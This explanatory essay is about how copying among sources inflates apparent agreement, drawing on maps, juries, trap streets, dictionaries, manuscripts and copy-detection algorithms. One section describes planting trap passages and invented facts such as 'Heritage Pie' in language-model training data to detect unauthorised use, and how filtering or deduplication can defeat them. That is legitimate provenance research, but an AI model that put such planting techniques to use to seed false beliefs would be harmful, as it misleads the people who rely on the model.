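Counting copies as separate maps is more misleading when a good map disagrees with them. Suppose three maps with a common origin show the island and a fourth, made independently, leaves it out. The fourth map's ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, which exactly cancels the single piece of evidence that the other three together provide, so the chance that the island exists falls back to 1%. A reader who treated all four maps as independent would put the chance at 45%.

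### What a majority is worth

Most people don't multiply odds, and simply believe what most sources say. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this is a good policy. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, concerns *n* voters choosing between two answers, where each is right with the same probability *p* and their successes are independent. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with each odd *n* and approaches certainty. That probability is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

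C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. Five independent sources that are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority about 84% of the time, and eleven give one 92% of the time. Five copies of one such source are still right only 70% of the time.

Copies can also outvote a source that is right. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives an example with three websites that list where five researchers work. A majority vote gets four of the five right and leaves the last undecided. When two more sites copy the least accurate of the three, the vote gets three of the five wrong, even though one of the original three sites is right about all five.

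Sources can fail Condorcet's test without copying one another. Jurors who vote in secret don't influence one another, but they have all heard the same witnesses. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that people share evidence in this way in arguably every courtroom and on many expert panels. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence correctly, but it doesn't help if the evidence is misleading.

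If we consider only cases where the shared circumstances are the same, such as captains who passed one iceberg in one fog bank, the remaining errors may well be independent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this restriction usually breaks the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is right more than half the time. In that fog most captains might be wrong, and adding captains would then make the majority less likely to be right. If each has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time. This is a reason to be wary of the witnesses to Dougherty Island even if none of them had looked at a chart.

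### The effective number of sources

Most sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. For the cases in between, statisticians use the effective number of sources:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of sources. The value of *r* is 0 if knowing that one source is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is, and 1 if the sources are always wrong together.

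The formula comes from asking how much an average of the sources would vary, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short derivation. Score each source 1 if it is wrong about an item and 0 if it is right. If each is wrong with probability *q*, one score has a variance (a measure of scatter) of *q*(1 − *q*). The average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, which is why more sources help. Correlation adds a term for every pair, and the variance of the average becomes

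*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The effective number is the number of independent sources whose average would vary by the same amount.

Ten sources with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent sources, and a hundred count as 1.98. The total never exceeds 1/*r*, however many sources we add. Even with a mild correlation of 0.1, a thousand sources count as fewer than ten. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached a similar result for numerical estimates, such as an island's longitude. The formula is now common in work on AI systems that judge other systems' answers, where *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges counted as about two independent ones.

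Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number of sources doesn't determine how often a majority will be right. Take five sources that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of *r* = 0.5, which makes them worth about 1.7 independent sources. They might all copy one source on half of the items and work independently on the rest, in which case the majority is right about 77% of the time. Or they might all be right on the easy 54% of items and work independently on the hard ones, where each is right only 35% of the time. Each source's accuracy and the correlation are unchanged, but the majority is now right only 65% of the time, so a reader would do better to rely on a single source.

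Because *r* is an average over pairs, the formula also undervalues a lone independent source. If five atlases copy one chart and five copy another, the average correlation is 0.44 and the effective number is exactly 2, which is correct. If nine copy one chart and the tenth is independent, the effective number falls to 1.2, because a simple average counts the copied chart nine times. A reader who knew the history could count each origin once and have two sources again. Finding out who copied whom can therefore add evidence without any new observations at the island's reported position.

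*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) considers someone who knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best result he can guarantee in the worst case. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, he can get that result by using one source and ignoring the others. So a reader who knows nothing about where his atlases came from can't count on ten of them to be better than the best one. Ignoring the other sources seems too pessimistic for most purposes, though, since the worst case is rare.

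### How sensible people settle on an error

The copiers described so far had no evidence of their own. Two papers published in 1992 showed that people who do have evidence can reasonably set it aside and follow others, and that a whole group can reach the wrong conclusion this way.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Banerjee describes two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer that tip. It cancels her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All hundred eat at A, although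 their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

None of them reasoned badly, but the people behind the second person could not tell from her choice what her tip had been. If she had acted on it and gone to B, the third person would have followed her there, and so would the rest. Banerjee shows that people might therefore agree beforehand to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

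Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often such a group goes wrong. To apply their model to maps, suppose an island is as likely to exist as not, and mapmakers decide in turn whether to show it. Each has a private letter from a captain, and each letter has a 70% chance of being right. Each mapmaker can see what earlier mapmakers decided, but not their letters.

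The first mapmaker follows his letter. The second can infer from the first map what was in that letter. If his own letter agrees, he draws the same map. If it disagrees, he has one letter on each side and tosses a coin. If the first two maps agree, the third mapmaker knows that the first letter supported them and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh his own letter, so he copies the maps even if his letter disagrees. Everyone after him does the same. This is an informational cascade, in which each person does best to follow the others regardless of his own information.

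If each letter is 70% accurate, the first two maps are both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, where 0.15 is the chance that the second mapmaker's letter is wrong but his coin picks the right answer. They are both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they differ, and the third mapmaker acts as if he were the first. About a quarter of cascades (0.195/0.79) are therefore wrong. A queue of a thousand mapmakers ends up right about 75% of the time, which is worse than a majority of three who never saw one another's work (78%).

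In the model, publishing the letters would solve this. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the model with a version in which people see their predecessors' evidence as well as their actions. Each new letter then adds to the shared evidence even if its owner ignored it, and a long enough run of contrary letters changes the group's conclusion. Louis-Gustave Binger did a little of this by using dashed lines to mark the routes he knew only by hearsay.

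Cascades in the model are also fragile. Every mapmaker in it knows that the thousandth map rests on no more evidence than the second, so publishing one contrary letter is enough to let the next mapmaker's own letter affect his decision again. Belief in the Mountains of Kong was much harder to overturn, probably because people counted each map as a separate finding. Someone who thinks a hundred separate findings agree will want a great deal of contrary evidence before he changes his mind.

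### Does a follower's agreement count for anything?

Philosophers have argued over the same problem with experts. They ask how much weight an outsider should give to a view that most experts in a field hold, if many of them took it from a few colleagues. Thomas Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Adam Elga held that another opinion should change our minds only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already counted, and thought this "completely uncontroversial".

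Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, had given the argument for this position in terms of probability. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, since they hold the same opinions, and yet a follower's agreement adds nothing. Let *H* be a claim, *X* the event that the guru believes it, and *Y* the event that a follower does. Once we know *X*, the follower's belief multiplies the odds on *H* by

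P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

A blind follower adopts all of the guru's beliefs, true or false, so both probabilities are 1. The ratio is still 1 for a follower who adopts only 80% of them, if he is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An atlas publisher who leaves out every fifth island to save space is also a non-discriminating reflector. His atlas differs from the chart he copied and may look like separate work, but the islands he kept are no more likely to be real than the ones he dropped.

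David Coady objects in the abstract of *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is "not in general true" and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He suggests instead that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, as Alexandra (2014) explains in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of that name. A scientist who has never studied the climate can still tell competent climate scientists from cranks, so his agreement with them is some evidence for their view even if he only repeats what they say.

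Coady is right that such a follower adds evidence, but Goldman's ratio already allows for it. Suppose that half of all chartmakers are careful and show only 2% of false islands, while the other half are careless and show 18%. Both groups show 90% of real islands. An outsider who can't tell the groups apart has to use the average of 10%, as in the earlier example, and gives an island on one chart an 8% chance of existing. Then a copier who can tell them apart, and who copies only careful chartmakers, reproduces the island. He knows nothing about the island, but his copy raises the chance that it exists to 31%, because it shows that the original chartmaker was careful. If a second copier with the same skill also reproduces it, the chance stays at 31%, because we already knew that the chartmaker was careful.

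Jennifer Lackey made a different argument against the principle in a 2013 paper. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates it with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Lackey thinks Chad's agreement counts for something if he used some judgement, by checking the answer or at least considering whether Beth was any good at logic. Otherwise he merely parroted her, which in Lackey's view is irrational, so we can discount his agreement for that reason without any principle about dependence.

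Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the way it walks, and one woman by the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say male and she says female, the chick is equally likely to be either. The millions count as one source because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

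He makes this the general test: an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. The test handles Lackey's cases well. Chad's copying Beth shows that he thinks she is competent, which adds something only if we didn't already know it. But Barnett recognises that an opinion can be unpredictable and still add nothing. Chad might roll a die, copy Beth on anything but a six, and write down the opposite on a six. We can't predict his answer, but it is worthless once we have Beth's. Goldman's ratio already covers this case, because Chad is just as likely to match Beth when she is wrong as when she is right.

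The two sides disagree less about the theory than about how people copy. Coady also defends rumours, arguing that people tend to pass on the ones they find plausible, so each retelling helps remove the implausible ones. Alexandra answers that a plausible rumour may still be false, and that a group with false beliefs will pass on the rumours that fit them. Alexandra accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they spread, but in a workplace people have a stake in the truth, some of their colleagues know the facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable. An engraver in London who copied the Mountains of Kong had none of these advantages, and the range seemed plausible only because it fitted a false theory about the Niger.

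### What we would need to know about a copier

Goldman's ratio for a copier is the share of true items he kept divided by the share of false items he kept. Barnett imagines that Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes. If a mapmaker likewise keeps every real island and catches half of the false ones, his copy has a ratio of 2, which raises the probability that our island exists from 8% to 15%. He would have to catch eight of every nine false islands for his copy to be as strong as evidence as an independent map.

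How much agreement among copiers tells us also depends on what they checked against. If three copiers each catch half of the errors, and their checks are unrelated, their agreement raises the probability that the island exists from 8% to 42%. If all three consult the same gazetteer, they catch the same errors, and the probability rises only to 15%, as it would with one copier. A program that imports a whole database without checking keeps true and false entries alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its copy doesn't change the probability.

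The weight of a copied entry also depends on the copier's motives. If a chartmaker keeps nearly every doubtful island for fear of shipwrecks, his decision to remove one is much stronger evidence than his decision to keep one. Suppose he drops 5% of false islands but only one real island in a thousand. Keeping an island then raises the odds that it is real by about 5%, while dropping it divides those odds by 50. By this reasoning, the French and Australian deletions of Sandy Island were much better evidence than all the charts that kept showing it.

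Readers seldom have these numbers, so they need a default assumption. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share a teacher or an authority. Goldman's view seems safer for reference sources, since they are normally made by copying. Anyone who wants to do better than a default has to test the copier with items already known to be false.

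## What do planted errors such as paper towns prove?

A mapmaker who suspected a rival of copying could plant a false detail in his own map and see whether it appeared in the rival's. Matching real towns would not prove copying. WRVO's *An Imaginary Town Becomes Real, Then Not. True Story* explains that a pirate could always answer that both maps described the same world. A surveyor cannot find an invented town, so it should reach a second map only through copying.

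A real town is about as likely to appear on the rival's map whether he copied or not, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose a copier takes half of a map's entries, and someone working independently has a one-in-a-million chance of inventing the same name for the same spot. Finding a single planted town on the rival's map then multiplies the odds that he copied by 500,000. But it doesn't show that he used the original, since he may have copied another copy.

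If the planted town is missing, we learn much less, because a rival who copied a tenth of the entries at random would have a 90% chance of avoiding a single trap. With twenty traps, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 12%.

Most map traps were small. GIM International's *Creative Traps in Maps* lists fake streets, dead ends, extra river bends and altered summit heights, which rarely mislead travellers. A planted street is called a trap street, and a settlement that exists only on a map is a paper town. Publishers seldom admit to either, so outsiders often can't tell a trap from a mistake or a joke. In the early 1970s, a fictitious Mount Richard stayed on maps of Boulder County, Colorado, for at least two years. The Denver Public Library attributes it to a county draughtsman, Richard Ciacci, who may have been protecting his work or may have just wanted a mountain named after himself.

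Traps may also have been rarer than people believed. In *An Historical Cartographic Analysis of Oil Company Road Maps* (2024), Byrne suggests that mapmakers exaggerated the number of traps to discourage copying. Such rumours could protect a map without making it less accurate.

### Agloe, New York

Otto G. Lindberg, who founded the General Drafting Company, and his assistant Ernest Alpers invented a hamlet near Roscoe, in the Catskill Mountains, and scrambled their initials to name it "Agloe". The best-documented account is Sam Roberts's 2014 report for the *New York Times*, reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *In search of Agloe*. Roberts traces the hamlet to a road map that the Standard Oil Company of New York (Socony) gave away at petrol stations in 1925. Byrne reproduces the name from a 1926 Socony map, so the many accounts that place the invention in the 1930s are wrong. General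 Drafting later put Agloe on its maps for Esso, another Standard Oil brand, which is why most people call it an Esso trap.

In 1930 a company bought a fishing spot in the area and called itself Agloe Lodge Farms. A local newspaper wrote in 1944 that one of the lodge's first guests, an official of a map publisher, had suggested that the owner "put the place on the map". Agloe then appeared on a map by Rand McNally, one of General Drafting's main competitors. When General Drafting accused it of copying, Rand McNally replied that the place was real. According to Roberts, the lodge supported that defence.

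The popular version has a general store instead of a lodge. On WRVO's site, the NPR journalist Robert Krulwich writes that the store's owners took the name from an Esso map, and that Rand McNally's designers found the store on an official county map. Gizmodo's *Why did this non-existent town show up on maps of New York?* says the county administration passed the name on. In Michigan Public's *With 'Paper Towns,' Author John Green Reopens Search For Agloe, N.Y.*, the novelist John Green, whose *Paper Towns* made Agloe famous, says there were also two houses. But longtime residents remember a lodge and say there was never a store.

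These accounts of the store are not independent. Krulwich and Gizmodo both credit a column on Big Think. Rand McNally's *Ask a Cartographer*, on the company's publishing site, matches Krulwich almost word for word. Both use the phrase "looked up the coordinates, and on the spot called Agloe" to describe how the designers found a building there. The company's page seems to rely on Krulwich's story, or on a copy of it, for what the company's own lawyers had argued.

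Sources also disagree about whether the dispute reached a court. Roberts reports that Rand McNally won a lawsuit. Krulwich describes a courtroom argument but only presumes the verdict. According to the Skeptical Science blog post *Creating reality from fiction*, Esso threatened to sue in the 1950s. Gizmodo mentions no trial. None of them names a case, a court or a year. The safest conclusion is that General Drafting complained and Rand McNally pointed to a real business, but that the lawsuit is unconfirmed.

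The trap failed as proof because people had adopted the name from the map. In 1925 an independent surveyor had practically no chance of writing "Agloe" at that spot. After 1930 he could have heard the name locally, so a match no longer ruled out honest work. Rand McNally may still have copied it. In 2016 members of a family that had sold land to the lodge company told a newspaper that they suspected the company was a front for Rand McNally. If they were right, Rand McNally had itself created the local use of the name that later served as its defense, but they offered only a suspicion.

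Unlike Sandy Island, an invented hamlet can become real because people believe in it, since it needs little more than a building and some people who use the name. In 1957 the *New York Times* recommended a scenic road "through Rockland and Agloe". In February 2014 the US Geological Survey entered "Agloe (Not Official)" in its place-name database. Google Maps, which had shown the hamlet since 2013, removed it on 17 March 2014, within hours of a question from Roberts's newspaper.

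### Invented people and words

Other reference works also contain planted entries. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* has a biography of the invented Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a fountain designer turned photographer who was known for her pictures of rural mailboxes and died in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. Her name has become a word for any fictitious entry.

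The *New Oxford American Dictionary* of 2001 included "esquivalience", defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities. Its editors had invented the word to protect the electronic edition, and it later appeared on Dictionary.com. A made-up word can stop working as a trap even more easily than a paper town, because dictionaries record the words people use and the entry becomes correct if enough people start using it.

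### Copying without infringement

A planted error can prove that someone copied a work and still leave its owner with no legal claim. The leading US case is *Feist v. Rural*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural Telephone Service, a small company in Kansas, refused to license its telephone listings to Feist Publications, which was compiling a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to catch copiers.

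Rural still lost, because a copyright owner must show both that it holds a valid copyright and that the defendant copied something original. The Court held that nobody can own a fact, however much work it took to collect. A compiler can own a creative selection or arrangement of facts, but an alphabetical list of everyone with a telephone in the area lacks that creativity.

Invented entries such as Rural's four fake subscribers are original in the ordinary sense, but in *Nester's Map v. Hagstrom* (1992), a federal court in New York rejected a copyright claim over false streets on a map. If publishers could claim copyright in inventions they had presented as facts, nobody could safely copy the true facts around them.

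The planted entries also showed that Feist's checking had failed to catch four nonexistent subscribers, even though the company had sent people to check listings and add addresses.

### Traps for language models

A language model doesn't normally reproduce its training data, so a copyright owner can't search that data for Agloe. Researchers instead test whether the model predicts a planted passage better than it would if the passage weren't in its training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried this on CroissantLLM, a fairly small model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was trained on three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

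The researchers had another language model generate trap passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They inserted each passage into a different public-domain book, in one to a thousand random places, and CroissantLLM's developers included the books in its training corpus. After training, the researchers measured how well CroissantLLM predicted each trap, compared with a model that had not seen it. They did the same for similar passages left out of the corpus.

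They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen planted passage as more familiar than a randomly chosen unplanted one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Length of trap | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

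Only long passages repeated many times left a clear trace. Repeating a hundred tokens a thousand times adds 100,000 tokens, which would roughly double the length of the average book in the experiment. Meeus and colleagues admit that few authors could accept this. They suggest that online publishers hide traps in parts of web pages that readers don't see, and they confirmed that a common web crawler picks up such text.

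Even in the best result, a single trap is weak evidence. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unplanted passages would catch only about 24% of planted ones. Averaging the scores of nine unrelated traps should raise that to about 88%. Surprising text also made better traps, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for predictable passages to 0.8 for very odd ones.

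Removing duplicates would undo most of the benefit of repeating a trap. If a developer's software kept one copy of each repeated passage, a trap inserted a thousand times would be reduced to a single copy, for which the AUC was 0.550. Meeus and colleagues reply that most developers remove only whole duplicate documents, because searching for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) proposed planting slightly different versions of one passage, which are harder for such software to match.

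### Heritage Pie

An invented fact doesn't need fixed wording. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dessert containing pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model wrote many different documents about it, and the researchers mixed them into training text. They then checked whether the trained model assigned a higher probability to "Heritage Pie is from Argentina" than to the same sentence with France or Japan.

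In models with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the difference became statistically significant with 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the training text. The signal weakened when the models were trained on up to ten times as much other text. The researchers also trained a finished seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 pie documents and 100 million ordinary tokens. After more training on trivia questions, it gave the planted answers 76.5% of the time.

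This is much closer to the logic of Agloe, because an owner can ask a commercial chatbot about the pie. If the owner picks each of the four details at random from a list of fifty, a model that wasn't trained on text about the pie has one chance in 6.25 million of getting all four right, whatever it answers. But the documents appeared in a short final stage of the seven-billion-parameter model's training, which probably made them easier for it to memorize than if they had been scattered through the earlier 2.5 trillion tokens.

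Cui and colleagues compared how well different traps survive filtering. A program that deletes long repeated passages removed about half of the identical English ones. It missed the pie documents, as well as random ten-character strings, which were too short for it to detect. A filter designed to find traps by looking for unusually frequent or hard-to-predict text found both the strings and the repeated passages. The pie documents looked like ordinary prose, so removing them would have meant discarding much of the real text too.

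The trap can still fail, as Agloe did. A model can learn about Heritage Pie from a recipe website that copied it, even if the model's developer never used the owner's pages. Cui and colleagues also printed the answers in their paper, so a later model may have learned them there.

Later work reports higher detection figures, but on weaker evidence. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, reports an AUC of 0.892 for a set of hidden phrases and other markers. He trained no model, and his simulation uses a formula that sets in advance how much more familiar a planted phrase will look, so the result mainly reflects his assumptions. His procedure is still useful in having the owner store a sealed list of the traps before publishing the documents, so that nobody can accuse the owner of choosing them afterwards.

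### A planted post in court

Traps work better against AI search services, which fetch pages when someone asks a question. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-collection firms, including SerpApi, which gathers Google's search results. Reddit alleged that it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's service returned its contents within hours. If so, the test shows that the text was copied and also indicates that it came through Google, since Reddit had left no other way to reach it.

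A federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss Reddit's suit against Perplexity and SerpApi, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported the decision in August. The legal claim concerns getting round technical barriers. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi took the text from Google, not Reddit. The judge in a similar suit by Google dismissed it that July but allowed Google to file again. As in *Feist*, the defendants could win the case even if they lose the argument about copying.

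### The cost of planting false facts

Planting a false fact to protect a work risks misleading people. Cui and colleagues answer that ordinary visitors never see their hidden text, and that it can harm only scrapers who had no right to take it. But it can also mislead people who use the scraper's model, because the question test succeeds only when the model gives false answers, and the model will give them to anyone who asks. Crawlers also collect pages for search engines and research archives, and an invented fact can spread far from there, as the invented disease bixonimania did.

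The harm depends mostly on the subject. A false statement about a dessert will rarely hurt anyone, but one of Weinberg's sample phrases is "quantum-resistant hashing uses the Weinberg transform", which a programmer might take seriously. Filters make the problem worse because they tend to let through traps that look like ordinary, plausible statements, which people are also most likely to believe.

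Owners can mark their material without planting falsehoods. Reddit needed only a post that existed nowhere else, and its contents could have been true. For training data, *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) warns that random strings and invented facts can damage a text's readability or meaning, and describes other researchers' attempts to mark text by rephrasing it. Kirchenbauer (2026) also favours rephrasing in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*. A program paraphrases the owner's documents, slightly favouring certain words chosen with a secret key, and a model trained on the paraphrases picks up a trace of the same preference. The documents can remain true, but the owner has to publish the paraphrases instead of the original wording, which would suit a product manual better than a novel.

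## How can shared mistakes show who copied whom?

A paper town exposes a copier only if someone planted it before the copying began. Accidental mistakes, which are common in reference sources, can also expose copying. Scholars who edit ancient texts have relied on such mistakes for about two hundred years. They rarely have the author's own manuscript, only later copies that disagree, so they need to know which copies descend from which before they can decide what the author wrote.

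The method is usually named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German classicist who used it in a famous edition of the Roman poet Lucretius. In *Principles and practice*, Chiesa (2020) credits many scholars and singles out Paul Maas, whose 1927 *Textkritik* gave the method its strictest form.

If two manuscripts have the same nonsense in the same place, one scribe probably copied the other, or both drew on an earlier manuscript that already had it. Shared correct readings don't help trace descent, because any number of scribes can copy a passage accurately. The error must be one that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately. It must also be hard to correct, or later scribes will have removed it from some of the descendants. Maas called such an error a *Leitfehler*. According to the University of Helsinki's *Leitfehler*, he had in mind the German word for an index fossil, the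 kind geologists use to date a layer of rock.

### A family tree for three manuscripts

Chiesa's example is the Roman writer Seneca's satire on the emperor Claudius, who died in AD 54. It survives in three main manuscripts from the ninth to the twelfth centuries, now in St Gallen (S), Valenciennes (V) and London (L). In one passage, a speaker asks what he should say of men "so many and so illustrious". S has the Latin words *ac talibus* here, which make sense, but V and L both have the nonsensical *actibus*, so they share an ancestor that S lacks.

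All three manuscripts have a form of *fama*, "fame", where Seneca must have written *Fabam*, part of a Roman expression for a worthless kind of theatre. They therefore all descend from one lost manuscript that already had this mistake. None of the three is the ancestor of the others. S is garbled in places where V and L are correct, V has errors that L lacks, and L is the youngest. The family tree looks like this:

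```
        O      Seneca's original (lost)
        |
        ω      lost copy: "fama" for "Fabam"
       / \
      S   α    lost copy: "actibus" for "ac talibus"
         / \
        V   L
```

V and L also share *nimium*, "too much", in place of *mimum*, "mime". Chiesa gives this little weight, because a scribe could easily have replaced the rare word with the common one, and two could have done so independently.

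The tree lets the editor count sources properly. If V and L agree against S, they count as only one source, because together they are evidence only of what was in α. If S and V agree against L, the editor can attribute L's reading to its own scribe. But the tree leads back only as far as ω. *Fabam* is in none of the three manuscripts, so editors had to restore it by conjecture.

### Contamination

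The tree assumes that each scribe worked from a single manuscript, called his exemplar. Many scribes used several, a practice textual scholars call contamination. A scribe might compare two manuscripts himself, or he might copy one that already recorded someone else's comparison. The classicist Martin West, quoted in the University of Antwerp's *contamination*, describes a copy with an alternative reading noted in its margin. The next scribe could keep both readings in their places, leave out the marginal one, swap the two, or put the marginal one into the text and drop the original. In the last case, nobody looking at the new copy could tell that the word came from a different manuscript.

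If a scribe copies manuscript A and occasionally consults B, his copy, D, will share some errors with A and others with B. D then fits nowhere on a tree in which each copy has one parent, which warns the editor that something is wrong. A more careful scribe causes a bigger problem for the method because, wherever one manuscript is wrong, he uses the other's reading and so produces a copy with hardly any errors. Chiesa points out that an editor may then mistake D for the best and most independent manuscript, although everything in it came from A and B.

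The scribe helped his readers by removing the errors, but he also removed the evidence of where his text came from. Maas thought the problem insoluble and wrote that "there is no remedy against contamination", as translated in the University of Helsinki's *Contamination*. Chiesa is less pessimistic, and compares the family tree to frictionless motion, which never occurs but still helps to explain real motion. In practice, editors use shared errors to work out the relationships where they can. For Seneca's satire, they draw the tree for the three old manuscripts and mostly leave out about forty later ones, many of them contaminated.

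### Putting a probability on copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the editor's reasoning into a formula for websites and databases. It compares two sources item by item. Let *t* be the number of items on which they give the same true value, *f* the number on which they give the same false value, and *d* the number on which they differ. The probability that they are dependent is 1 / (1 + *Q*), where

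*Q* = [(1 − *α*)/*α*] × [(1 − *ε*)/(1 − *ε* + *cε*)]^*t* × [*ε*/(*cn* + *ε* − *cε*)]^*f* × [1/(1 − *c*)]^*d*.

*Q* is the odds that the sources are independent. The first bracket gives the prior odds, with *α* as the prior probability of dependence. The error rate *ε* is the chance that a source working independently gets an item wrong. The copying rate *c* is the chance that a copier copied any given item, and *n* is the number of possible false values for each item. The last three brackets are likelihood ratios for independence against copying.

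With a prior of 0.5, the first bracket is 1. If the error rate is 0.2, the copying rate is 0.8 and each item has 10 possible false values, the others work out as follows:

| What the two sources do | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on odds of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | divided by 1.2 |
| Give the same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | divided by 40 |
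| Give different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | multiplied by 5 |

The second row shows why shared errors are such useful evidence of copying. Two independent sources are both wrong 4% of the time, and even then they have only a one in ten chance of giving the same wrong value. When one source copies the other, a single mistake in the original is enough to give both the same wrong value.

Dong and colleagues apply the formula to the earlier example of five websites that list researchers' employers. Italics mark the wrong employers. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 added an error of its own.

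| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | *Berkeley* | MSR | MSR | *AT&T* | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |
| Source 4 | MIT | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |
| Source 5 | *MS* | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |

Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones. Dividing by 1.2 twice and by 40 three times brings the odds of independence down to about one in 94,000, so the probability of dependence is above 0.9999. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two. Their odds of independence are 25 divided by 1.2 three times, or about 14.5 to one, so the probability of dependence is about 0.065.

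### Finding the truth and the copying together

This calculation assumed that we already knew which values were false. Someone comparing real websites is usually trying to find that out, and can't simply assume that the majority is right. In the table, that assumption would make UWisc, BEA and UW correct. Sources 3 and 4 would then share five "true" values, and the formula would give a probability of dependence of only 0.71. Sources 1 and 2, which didn't copy, would share two "false" values and get a probability of 0.99.

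Dong and colleagues avoid this by working in repeated rounds. In the first round, their program estimates the probability of copying, allowing that each shared value could be true or false. It then takes a vote in which copies count for less. The first source to give a value gets a full vote, and each later one gets only the probability that it did not copy that value from the sources already counted. The three votes for BEA therefore add up to about 1.24. The program treats the winning values as true, estimates the copying again, and repeats until the winners stop changing.

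With the paper's settings, the program first calculates a 0.87 probability that sources 1 and 2 are dependent. Google still leads UW as Halevy's employer, by 1.3 votes to 1.24. Once the program treats Google as true, the probability of dependence drops to 0.18 and Google's total rises to 1.85. The loop gets four of the five employers right but still chooses BEA for Carey. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. In the fourth round, it chooses UCI, the right answer for Carey.

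The researchers then tried the method on real data from AbeBooks, a website where many bookshops sell. They used 24,364 listings from 877 shops to work out who wrote 1,263 computer science books. On average, a book had 19 listings and four different author lists. When checked against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books, a simple majority vote was right for 71. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79, while allowing for copying instead raised it to 83. Doing both gave 87, and also treating similar author lists as partial support for one another gave 89.

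The program marked 508 pairs of shops as probably dependent. It estimated that ten shops had more than ten copiers each, and these ten listed far more books than most. A majority vote among the ten was right for only 58% of books, so the most copied shops were unreliable sources.

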